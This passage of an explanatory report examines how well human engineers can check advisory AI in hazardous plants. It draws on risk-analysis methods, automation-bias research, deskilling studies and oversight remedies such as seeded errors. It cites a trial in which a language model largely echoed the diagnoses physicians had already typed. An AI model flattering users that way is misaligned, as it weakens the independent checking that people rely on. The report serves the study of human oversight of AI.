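Chemical and fuel companies often estimate accident risk with layer-of-protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often a dangerous event would start, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a fault would overfill a tank once every ten years. If operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

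Analysts can usually claim, at best, that an operator's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator HSE, classifies an alarm that depends on an operator as a low-integrity function if the claimed risk reduction is tenfold or less. If the claimed reduction is greater, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a stricter engineering standard.

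A UK group of regulators and companies adopted the same tenfold limit after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. Its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, requires a plant that claims more to have a specialist estimate the chance of human error in observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The group also supported industry advice against claiming more than a hundredfold reduction for any function that includes an operator. The tenfold limit is a convention, not a measured average, and the group accepts that analysts may need to assume less protection if operators could be short of time.

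Even the tenfold credit has conditions. According to Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, an analyst can use one failure in ten without further calculation only if:

- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and correct the problem;
- the operator has explicit criteria and instructions for the response;
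- the response does not involve several people; and
- the operator can tell whether the response is working.

If any of these is missing, the plant must justify the figure by calculation or with its own data, such as records of timed drills. Bridges and colleagues also give no credit for a response by an operator whose own error started the event, because whatever caused the error, such as fatigue or distraction, may still be present. These consultants generally favour human responses, partly because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown, but people can also dismiss a real alarm, as the staff at Marshall did during a leak.

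An engineer who checks an AI system's output may not meet these conditions. The credit is for responding to an alarm, but when an AI system misses a fault, the engineer has nothing to respond to. The plant may have no written criteria for rejecting a diagnosis, and an engineer who wrongly accepts one may see no sign of the mistake for weeks. The plant therefore can't assume that a check of AI output qualifies for the tenfold credit.

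An advisory AI system also cannot count as a layer of protection by itself. Chambers (2016) explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* that a layer must detect the problem, decide what to do and do it. An AI system with no control over equipment cannot complete the last step, so the AI and the operator together make up at most one layer. According to Chambers, who assessed fuel companies' analyses after Buncefield, HSE would also refuse credit if the operator relied on the same sensor as the plant's control system or had other demands on their time.

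AI advice can even weaken a layer that a plant already counts on. Suppose the controllers on the gas network respond correctly to a leak alarm 90% of the time, just enough for the tenfold credit. The company then installs the alarm ranker, and in 5% of cases it ranks the alarm so low that nobody sees it in time. Correct responses fall to 85.5%, so the layer now fails about one time in seven. To get back to 90%, the controllers would have to respond correctly in nearly 95% of the remaining cases. The ranker might help them do that, but the company would have to show that it does.

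### Multiplying two miss rates

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make particular mistakes. For a person who checks an AI system, the calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

An engineer is often more likely to miss a fault that the AI has already missed than to miss a fault in general. Out of 10,000 faults, an AI system with a 5% miss rate misses 500. If the engineer missed those at an ordinary rate of 1%, only five would get past both. But the 500 are not a random sample, and may include many faint signals or faults hidden by a broken sensor. The engineer may also have seen the AI's reassuring answer before looking.

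The standard method for adjusting the second probability comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis* (1983), which concentrates on nuclear plants. A 1980 draft, published by the NRC, gives the reason for the adjustment. It uses 0.003 as a general probability of error in a single task. If two tasks are independent, the probability of error in both is then nine in a million, which the draft calls "an unbelievably low figure for most human actions".

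They defined five levels of dependence between one task and the next. If *N* is the probability of failing the second task in isolation, its probability after a failure in the first is:

*P* = *N* + *d* × (1 − *N*)

Here *d* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for independent tasks to 1 for complete dependence. The three levels in between set *d* to 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2. The table applies the formulas to the AI system that misses 5% of faults and the engineer who misses 1% when working alone.

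| Dependence | Formula | Engineer's miss rate on faults the AI missed | Faults missed by both | Reduction in the AI's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 1% | 0.05% | 100 times |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 6.0% | 0.30% | 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 15% | 0.76% | 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 50.5% | 2.5% | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | None |

The handbook's formulas are meant for successive human actions, so here they only illustrate how much dependence could matter. Even low dependence leaves six times as many missed faults as independence. A tenfold reduction would require *d* to be below about 9%, between low and moderate dependence.

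A more skilful engineer adds little protection when the engineer's misses are highly dependent on the AI's. If the engineer missed only 0.1% of faults when working alone, the share of faults missed by both would fall tenfold under independence, but only from 2.53% to 2.50% under high dependence, because the engineer's ordinary skill has little to do with why they miss these faults.

With high or complete dependence, the pair misses more faults than the engineer would miss alone. Overlapping blind spots can't explain this, because if the engineer still missed only 1% of all faults, the pair could miss at most 1%, even if the AI missed all the same ones. The pair can miss 2.5% only if the AI has made the engineer worse at finding faults, perhaps because the engineer has stopped looking wherever the AI reports nothing. In this example, the engineer would do better alone if *d* were above about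 19%.

### How much dependence is realistic?

Little evidence supports the values of *d*. The handbook rejects a logarithmic scale because it produced joint error rates that seemed too low to believe, and steps of about 25%, 50% and 75% because they put low dependence too far from zero. The NRC draft describes the chosen values as "interim".

Analysts have used THERP's dependence values for more than four decades. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values never had a documented technical basis. They calculated the degree of dependence, *d*, from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence.

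These estimates are preliminary and probably too high as a general guide. Each rests on only one or two students who failed both actions in a pair. The published list includes no pairs with an estimate of zero, meaning pairs where no student failed both actions. Yang and Park also had to assume the basic error rate, because they could not measure it separately from the influence of earlier actions.

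Rearranging the handbook's formula gives a rough value of *d* for the experiments with automated aids. In Skitka's flying task, the miss rate was 41% with a silent aid and 3% with no aid, which gives a *d* of about 39%. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the error rate was 13 in 28 with an advisory aid and 1 in 14 with no aid, which gives a *d* of about 42%, although the true value could be quite different because the experiment had so few people.

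If *d* were 40% in the worked case, the AI and the engineer would miss about 2% of faults, twice as many as the engineer alone. Professionals who know their plant may depend on an aid less than the students in these experiments did. Skitka's students also made many more errors without the aid than this engineer would, so the aid still improved their overall score. An AI system is most likely to lower the performance of people who are already very good at the task.

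### What makes two checks fail together

The NRC draft uses a tax return to explain dependence. If a customer gives an accountant a false but believable record of expenses, the accountant's calculations cannot expose it. If the customer fills in the form and checks the sums by adding each column from top to bottom again, dependence is high. Adding from bottom to top makes it low, though a badly written 3 may still be misread as an 8. Waiting a day may make the second calculation independent, but a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction will probably misunderstand it again.

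If a sensor is wrong, an engineer who checks an AI diagnosis against the same readings the AI used will reach the same wrong conclusion, however carefully the engineer works. A 1% miss rate from tests with working sensors would therefore be too optimistic, because those tests leave out the cases where the engineer and the AI are most likely to fail together.

Seeing the AI's answer first can make an engineer's judgement depend on it, even if the readings are correct. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that dependence between larger tasks comes from a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. By contrast, they argue, a slip such as pressing the wrong button need not make the next error more likely. By this reasoning, an AI system that displays an obviously impossible pressure may do little harm. A plausible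 but wrong explanation, such as a "sensor fault", is more dangerous because the engineer may use it to interpret every later reading.

Whaley and Kelly think analysts often assume too much dependence between human errors, meaning that one mistake makes the next more likely. Their example is a shut-down reactor that lost about 2,000 gallons of cooling water through an open relief valve before the operators isolated the leak, within 17 minutes. Analysts later studied a hypothetical sequence in which the operators fail to recognise the loss, but the falling water level eventually disturbs the pumps and sets off alarms. Whaley and Kelly argue that these alarms would force the operators to reconsider, so the earlier mistake would not make the next one more likely.

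The same could happen with a wrong AI diagnosis, if the fault later produces a signal that nobody can ignore. But new information helps only if people believe it, and Whaley and Kelly accept that people can explain it away. Many faults that advisory AI might miss, such as a slowly growing crack, may give no second warning before an accident.

Time pressure can make the engineer both worse at the task and more dependent on the AI. If it raised the engineer's own miss rate from 1% to 10%, joint misses under low dependence would rise from 0.30% to 0.73%. Time pressure might also lead the engineer to skip the gauges and accept the AI's answer, which would raise *d*. Whaley and Kelly warn against counting the same time pressure twice, so an analyst would need to know which of these effects had occurred.

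Adding another person gives less protection than multiplying the individual miss rates would suggest. In SPAR-H, a simplified method used in nuclear risk analysis, analysts normally assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third. This rule applies when the checkers look over an operator's shoulder, especially if they know and trust one another. Suppose a supervisor who would also miss 1% of faults when working alone reviews the engineer's work on the AI diagnosis. With low dependence for the engineer and moderate dependence for the supervisor, about 0.045% of faults get past all three. If their errors were fully independent, the figure would be 0.0005%, about 90 times lower.

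### Several tools built on one model

A plant might use one AI tool to diagnose faults and a second to review the diagnoses. If both run on the same language model, they may misread the same record for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For hardware that shares a design or maintenance team, they can model such failures with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect all the units at once.

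Suppose two tools each miss 5% of faults. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 0.25%. If 20% of each tool's misses had a shared cause, the calculation would be:

0.20 × 5% + (0.80 × 5%)² = 1% + 0.16% = 1.16%

That is more than four times the independent figure. The 20% is invented, and the real share would depend on the model, the training data and the documents that both tools search. Two tools from different companies could share all three. Their agreement might then reassure an engineer without adding much evidence. An update to the shared model could also introduce the same error into both tools at once.

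The handbook's draft has a similar example, in which a technician uses one set of test equipment to calibrate three safety settings. If each setting had an independent 1% chance of error, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the draft also puts the chance of setting up the equipment wrongly at 1%, and a technician who does so will miscalibrate the first setting without noticing. The draft estimates that the technician will become suspicious at the second setting 90% of the time and will otherwise get all three wrong. The probability of three errors is then one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if the errors were independent.

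These numbers are the authors' judgement, but the example shows how people can catch a common-cause error. The technician becomes suspicious because a second setting unexpectedly needs changing. If two AI tools share an error, they may agree with each other, and an engineer who compares them would then get no such clue.

### Analysing the person and the AI as one system

Some safety researchers now ask whether analysts should estimate the reliability of the person and the AI together. Bye (2026) raises this question for nuclear plants in *AI and Operational Boundaries* but does not propose a new calculation. He argues that existing methods can still work if they start from the person's role. He also argues that developers should test people and AI together in simulators. He expects oversight to be easier outside the control room, where people have more time, but warns that maintenance errors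 can leave hidden faults in a plant.

Bye also contrasts an AI system that is right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where he puts acceptable failure rates at around one in a million. If a human check were the only other protection, meeting that rate would require the person to miss no more than about one in 60,000 of the AI's errors. The tenfold credit falls short of that by a factor of 6,000. Plants have other layers of protection, and not every AI error leads to an accident, but a human check alone could not make up the difference.

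Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, use a hazard analysis that treats the person and the AI as joint controllers. They list ways a transfer of control could go wrong, such as the person continuing to watch warning signs instead of taking over, or the AI asking for help too late. However, they apply the analysis only to systems that share control or run the plant under supervision, not to decision support. The method identifies possible failures but does not estimate how likely they are.

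A newer NRC method comes closer to a usable calculation. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell analysts to work out how a first human failure changes the conditions for a second. The two may be connected by people, place, timing, procedures, or the plant functions and systems involved. In the quick version of the method, the analyst gives each relevant effect a value and combines them:

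*P* = 1 − (1 − *N*) × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × …

With only one effect, this is algebraically the same as the handbook's formula. But the analyst has to identify each cause of dependence separately, so a plant can see which one to reduce. The NRC took public comments on the method until January 2026, according to the docket sheet for *Comment on Research Information Letter Report* (Joshi, 2026).

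The method covers pairs of human failures. An analyst could replace the first failure with an AI system's miss, but would then need a value for how much the AI's answer affects the person. Data are scarce even for human pairs. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) lists dependency and errors of commission among the key gaps in the data for human reliability analysis.

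For advisory AI, the most useful figure would be how often people miss the faults that the AI missed, both with and without seeing its output. Ordinary operation would provide such cases slowly, because an AI system that misses 5% of faults would have to analyse about 2,000 faults to produce 100 misses. In the worked case, the engineer would miss about six of those 100 under low dependence and 15 under moderate dependence, a difference that random variation could still partly obscure.

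Simulator trials could supply cases faster. Researchers could count the faults that both the crew and the AI miss, so they would not need to estimate dependence. The result would apply to the version of the AI tested and to crews with similar experience using it.

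## What happens to checking over long use, and what keeps it effective?

People tend to check an AI system less as it proves reliable, because each check takes time and rarely finds an error. Checking can be more effective when people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, can verify its claims quickly, and have experienced its failures in training. However, most of the evidence comes from doctors, students and online workers in sessions lasting hours, so it is unclear how well these measures would work over years in a plant.

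### When a check is not worth the engineer's time

Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 AI diagnoses a year. A proper check takes ten minutes of the engineer's time, worth $20, and catches 80% of wrong diagnoses. One diagnosis in 1,000 is wrong, and one in 10,000 is wrong in a way that would cause a failure costing the plant $5 million. Blame and career damage from such a failure would cost the engineer the equivalent of $50,000.

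| | Cost of one check | Expected loss that the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | $20 | 0.8 × $5,000,000 / 10,000 = $400 |
| Engineer | $20 of time needed for other work | 0.8 × $50,000 / 10,000 = $4 |

Checking is worthwhile for the engineer if more than one diagnosis in 2,000 is dangerously wrong, and for the plant if more than one in 200,000 is. If the tool improved from one dangerous error in 1,000 diagnoses to one in 10,000, checking would therefore stop being worthwhile for the engineer, who would get back only a fifth of what each check takes. The plant would still get back 20 times what it puts in.

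Few engineers would do this calculation, but experience pushes them toward the same conclusion. An engineer who properly checked all 1,000 diagnoses would have a 45% chance of catching no errors that year, and a 92% chance of catching no dangerous ones. An engineer who has stopped checking also finds no errors, and can easily conclude that the tool doesn't make any. Checking is also tiring. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how researchers at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

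Skipping a check can be the right choice for the plant too. If the failure would cost $100,000, a check would prevent an expected loss of only $8. When checking is a burden, some people stop using the AI instead. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites Lebovitz and colleagues' field study of radiologists in three departments. In two, reconciling the AI's findings with their own was so demanding that the radiologists left the AI out of their final judgements.

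There is little direct evidence that checking declines over months. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, a longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference to checking, but the experiments lasted only hours. The calculation shows why a decline is likely but does not predict how fast it would happen.

### Slow work on safety documents

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, considers how long use of AI might affect people who review nuclear risk analyses and other safety evidence. Stein accepts that these reviewers have advantages over a pilot or a control-room operator. A review can take months, several people examine the same submission, and they have to write down their reasons.

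Stein expects other problems to develop over those months. Reviewers may start to treat the AI's silence as evidence that a document has no flaws. Because few people can take in a large submission in full, they may leave the densest analyses to the AI and gradually lose the ability to do that work themselves. Each may also assume that a colleague has checked the output. Written reasons protect against this only if the reviewer did the reasoning. He warns that reviewers who copy the AI's text into the record "preserve the form of review while weakening its function".

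Stein states that direct evidence is limited because large-scale use of AI in nuclear regulatory review has barely begun, so he argues from aviation, medicine and the military. In one case from 2003, operators of Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and a US aircraft after trusting the system's wrong identification of each as a threat. Three people died. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and organisational culture, which is why Stein considers the case relevant to a regulator. The case shows that an organisation can leave its staff unprepared to question a machine. But the Patriot crews had very little time to decide, so it is weak evidence of how often a reviewer with three months and a full set of documents would miss an error.

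### Skill after months with an AI

A person can check an AI system only if they can still do enough of its task to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence on whether that ability declines comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

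The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The estimated fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of centres without AI. Other changes that winter could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list might have fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long each examination lasted, which could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.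 The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the rate before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the AI raised detection, as it should have, and the rate was still lower than before, a change in patients or workload seems at least as likely an explanation as a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already become worse through using it.

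It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it. A tired or inattentive doctor could recover quickly, but one who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often 13 doctors detected a growth of at least 5 millimetres during colonoscopy. The trial covered 5,013 examinations in three phases (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

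| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may have been temporary. Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them. Given the margin of error in their result, it is also plausible that they declined from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland.

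*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study is an early warning, and its figures should not be applied to plants. Plant engineers could be more vulnerable in one respect, because the Polish doctors practised several times a week, whereas an engineer might diagnose a particular pump fault without help once in five years.

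### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An engineer who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's has at least one judgement the AI could not have influenced. Researchers call designs that require this step "cognitive forcing" because they make people think before they can accept an answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to choose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

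| Ingredient correctly identified | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs did not reduce the overall benefit of the AI. When the AI was wrong, they recovered only 19 of the 41 percentage points that people lost by seeing its suggestion immediately. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports slowing people down in some way, but not specifically making them answer first. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex to use.

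Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. An employer can't assume that everyone who is forced to pause will use the time to think.

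*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test on professionals, in which seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a language model. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources only. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

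These scores don't show that judging first is useless. The AI scored about 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors in its answers, so physicians who simply agreed with it would have done well. The trial would have needed planted errors to measure whether judging first protects physicians from the AI's mistakes. The physicians' first answers did help show how the AI changed their minds. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

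Everett and colleagues also found that a physician's answer can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it had already been given the physician's answer. An engineer who types "I think it's the bearing" into an assistant may therefore get little more than agreement. The engineer should record the judgement where the AI cannot read it until the AI has given its own.

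The main drawback of requiring a prior judgement is that it takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Stein would require one only for findings that matter to safety. Suppose an analysis takes three hours by hand and 30 minutes with AI. If a plant also required a full analysis by hand for 5% of findings, the average time per finding would rise from 30 minutes to 39, which still saves most of the time. A two-minute note of the likely cause would add less time, but it would be a weaker check.

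### Explanations that make checking cheap

If a check took two minutes instead of ten, it would cost the engineer in the calculation $4, the same amount it saves them. Explanations can shorten checks, but only if people can verify them faster than they could do the task themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition.

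An operator can quickly check "Bearing temperature on pump B has risen 12 degrees since Monday" against a trend display, but a fluent paragraph about why bearings fail takes longer to check and may simply be persuasive. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that in a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin disease, non-experts became more accurate with explanations largely because they deferred to the AI, and that explanations from a language model were especially convincing.

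Studies of professionals conflict on how much explanations help. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result among 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI. An answer alone added 5 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

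Part of the advantage may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare answer. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 65% of cases. The list still performed poorly, even though doctors know the format well and it should encourage them to consider alternatives. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that the list increased the risk of following wrong suggestions. This matters for plant software that ranks possible causes, because a ranked list can look like a balanced review and still steer people to its first entry.

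Step-by-step reasoning does not always solve this problem either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians did better with AI-generated lists of diagnoses, but biased output markedly reduced the gain, and adding the model's reasoning did not restore it. Radiologists can compare each step with an image, but when the reasoning concerns something the reader cannot see, reading more of it may not help.

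Stein recommends linking every AI finding to the document, standard or fact it is based on. The links require little effort from users and make some errors easy to find, but not records that the AI missed.

### Showing uncertainty

A tool could also direct people's limited effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the strongest test of this on professionals. Physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and Qazi and colleagues had inserted a serious error into the recommendations for three of them. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the score and traffic light from the ratings of three other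 language models.

The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. It is unclear from the trial how much of the difference came from the general accuracy figure and how much from the traffic light.

In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Those participants did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A specific warning from another source may therefore work better than a confidence figure from the same AI.

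Half the cases in the physicians' trial contained a planted error, so there were many errors for the warning light to flag. In a plant where one diagnosis in 1,000 is wrong, most warnings would be false alarms, and engineers might learn to ignore them. A green light could also do harm. If the other models made the same mistake as the first, they would approve it, and the engineer would have even less reason to check. The running cost is low because computers do the extra work.

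Wording may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute gave participants in a medical task the same information as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, and found an advantage in emphasising the risk. It is easy to write "wrong in 6% of cases" instead of "94% accurate".

### Training and accountability

Telling people that a machine can fail is less effective than letting them see it fail. In 2008 Bahner and colleagues tested this on 24 people in a process-control simulation with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest only heard that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an earlier failure also made people less likely to follow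 a wrong diagnosis.

Both were short laboratory experiments, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. An engineer who sees three planted failures in January and then 900 correct diagnoses may be no more careful by December than one who never saw the failures. Plants that already train crews on simulators could fairly cheaply include wrong AI advice in that training each year.

General training about AI offers weaker protection. The AI-trained physicians who did worse with flawed advice than with correct advice had all completed a 20-hour course, and about 70% in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. Physicians can also misjudge what helps them. AHRQ PSNet's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019)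 describes a randomised trial without AI in which a debiasing exercise did not improve diagnoses, even though participants believed it worked.

Engineers have a greater stake in finding errors when they are personally accountable. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues made students accountable for different parts of a simulated flying task. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Stein concludes from this work that feeling personally responsible protects people better than following a procedure does. Signing a form may therefore add little if the engineer doesn't expect anyone to ask how they reached the decision.

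Punishment would be a poor way to create that responsibility. In the calculation, a ten-minute check becomes worth the engineer's time only if their loss from a failure rises from $50,000 to $250,000. The threat of such a large loss could lead engineers to hide mistakes, or to reject good advice because they feel safer defending their own judgment. Asking them to explain a few randomly chosen decisions to a colleague would cost less and would make careful work visible even when nothing had gone wrong.

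### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is an obvious safeguard, but pairs of students in Skitka's flying task did no better than students working alone.

People may also check less because someone else is checking too. If the engineer in the calculation catches 80% of errors, adding an equally careful and fully independent colleague would raise that to 96%. But if each relied on the other and checked only a random half of the diagnoses, together they would catch 64%, less than one careful engineer would catch with the same total number of checks.

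A second reviewer is therefore most useful if they work from the original evidence, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Because this means doing the job twice, plants could reserve this stricter form of review for the safety work where they already require independent verification.

### Seeded errors and work without the AI

A plant can also insert known errors into the AI's output and see whether anyone finds them. This measures engineers' checking and also changes their experience of it, because they now find something fairly often when they check. If one diagnosis in 50 contained an inserted error, and missing it cost the engineer the equivalent of $1,000 in embarrassment and retraining, the expected benefit of a check would rise by $16, to $20, and so cover its cost.

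Stein recommends periodic blind tests of this kind but cites no trial of them in safety review. A seeded diagnosis must never lead to work on a real pump, so the software would have to reveal the error as soon as someone accepted it. Simulators and document reviews are safer places to start. The seeded errors must also resemble those the AI really makes, or staff will learn to spot seeded errors instead of real ones.

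Periodic work without the AI is meant to preserve the skill that checking requires. Stein recommends a regular schedule, and points out that the plant must keep the old tools, data and procedures available. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose tracking the results as a rate of change:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between tests

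If a team diagnosed 88% of test faults correctly in January and 82% in July, its drift would be −1 percentage point a month. The measures were tested only in a computer simulation, so there is no evidence yet of what rate of drift should concern plant managers.

The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI is enough to maintain skill. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half their examinations without it, far more unaided work than any plant is likely to schedule, yet their detection rate in those examinations fell. The fall may not have been a loss of skill, but if it was, regular practice did not prevent it. Unaided work may be more useful for measuring skill than for maintaining it.

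| Remedy | Who took part in the tests | Evidence against wrong AI advice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Online workers; physicians | Helped online workers; no planted errors for physicians | Time for an unaided judgement |
| Explanations | Radiologists and other clinicians | Mixed | Small if users can verify them quickly |
| Displayed uncertainty | Physicians | Helped in one trial | False alarms and false reassurance |
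| Training with AI failures | Laboratory participants | More checking, but still incomplete | Simulator time |
| Personal accountability | Students | Less automation bias | Possible fear and concealment |
| Second reviewer | Students, in pairs | No clear benefit when both saw the aid | A second person's time |
| Seeded errors | Recommended only | None | Preparation, and safeguards against acting on them |
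| Periodic work without AI | Recommended only | None | Slower work on those days |

### What a plant could record

Many plants could easily record how often staff accept the AI's output, but a high acceptance rate can result from either excellent checking or no checking. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 diagnoses, of which 20 are wrong. A careful engineer rejects 18 of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 10 of the 980 correct ones, for an acceptance rate of 97.2%. A colleague who rejects 28 diagnoses at random to look diligent has the same rate but will probably catch one error or none. Someone who accepts everything has a rate of 100%, and so would a perfect checker if the AI made no errors.

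A plant can tell these people apart by seeding errors and counting how many each catches, because it knows which outputs are wrong. It needs a fair number of seeded errors to measure this well. If staff caught 27 out of 30, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 75%, a plant would need about 100 seeded errors in each period it compared. If it seeded one error in every 50 diagnoses, each period would have to cover 5,000 diagnoses, or a year's work for five engineers. A small plant might have to pool its results with other plants that use the same tool.

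Other records would help to explain a change:

- the engineer's judgement before and after seeing the AI's, where the plant asks for both
- how often staff reject correct output, including correct cases mixed in with the seeded errors
- the reasons staff give when they disagree with the AI, and whether they turned out to be right
- scores on the same kinds of fault without the AI

Logs of which screens people opened are weaker evidence, as the life-support experiments showed.

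Stein suggests that a fall in how often staff change the AI's output may be an early sign of over-reliance. The fall may also mean that the AI has improved. If staff still catch as many seeded errors, the tool is probably better. If they catch fewer, they have probably stopped checking.

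## Are restrictions by tier justified?

There is a good case for letting an AI system advise before it may act, because people can then catch some of its mistakes and learn how often it makes them. This is a much weaker reason to treat advice as low-risk, because the usual tiers depend on what a system has permission to do, and a tool with no authority can still change what people decide. Other grading methods would sort the same tools quite differently.

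### The case for starting with information

Suppose a gas company buys a program that judges whether a leak alarm is real. The company could let the program display its judgement, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. Starting with only displaying the judgement has several advantages, each of which depends on the controllers.

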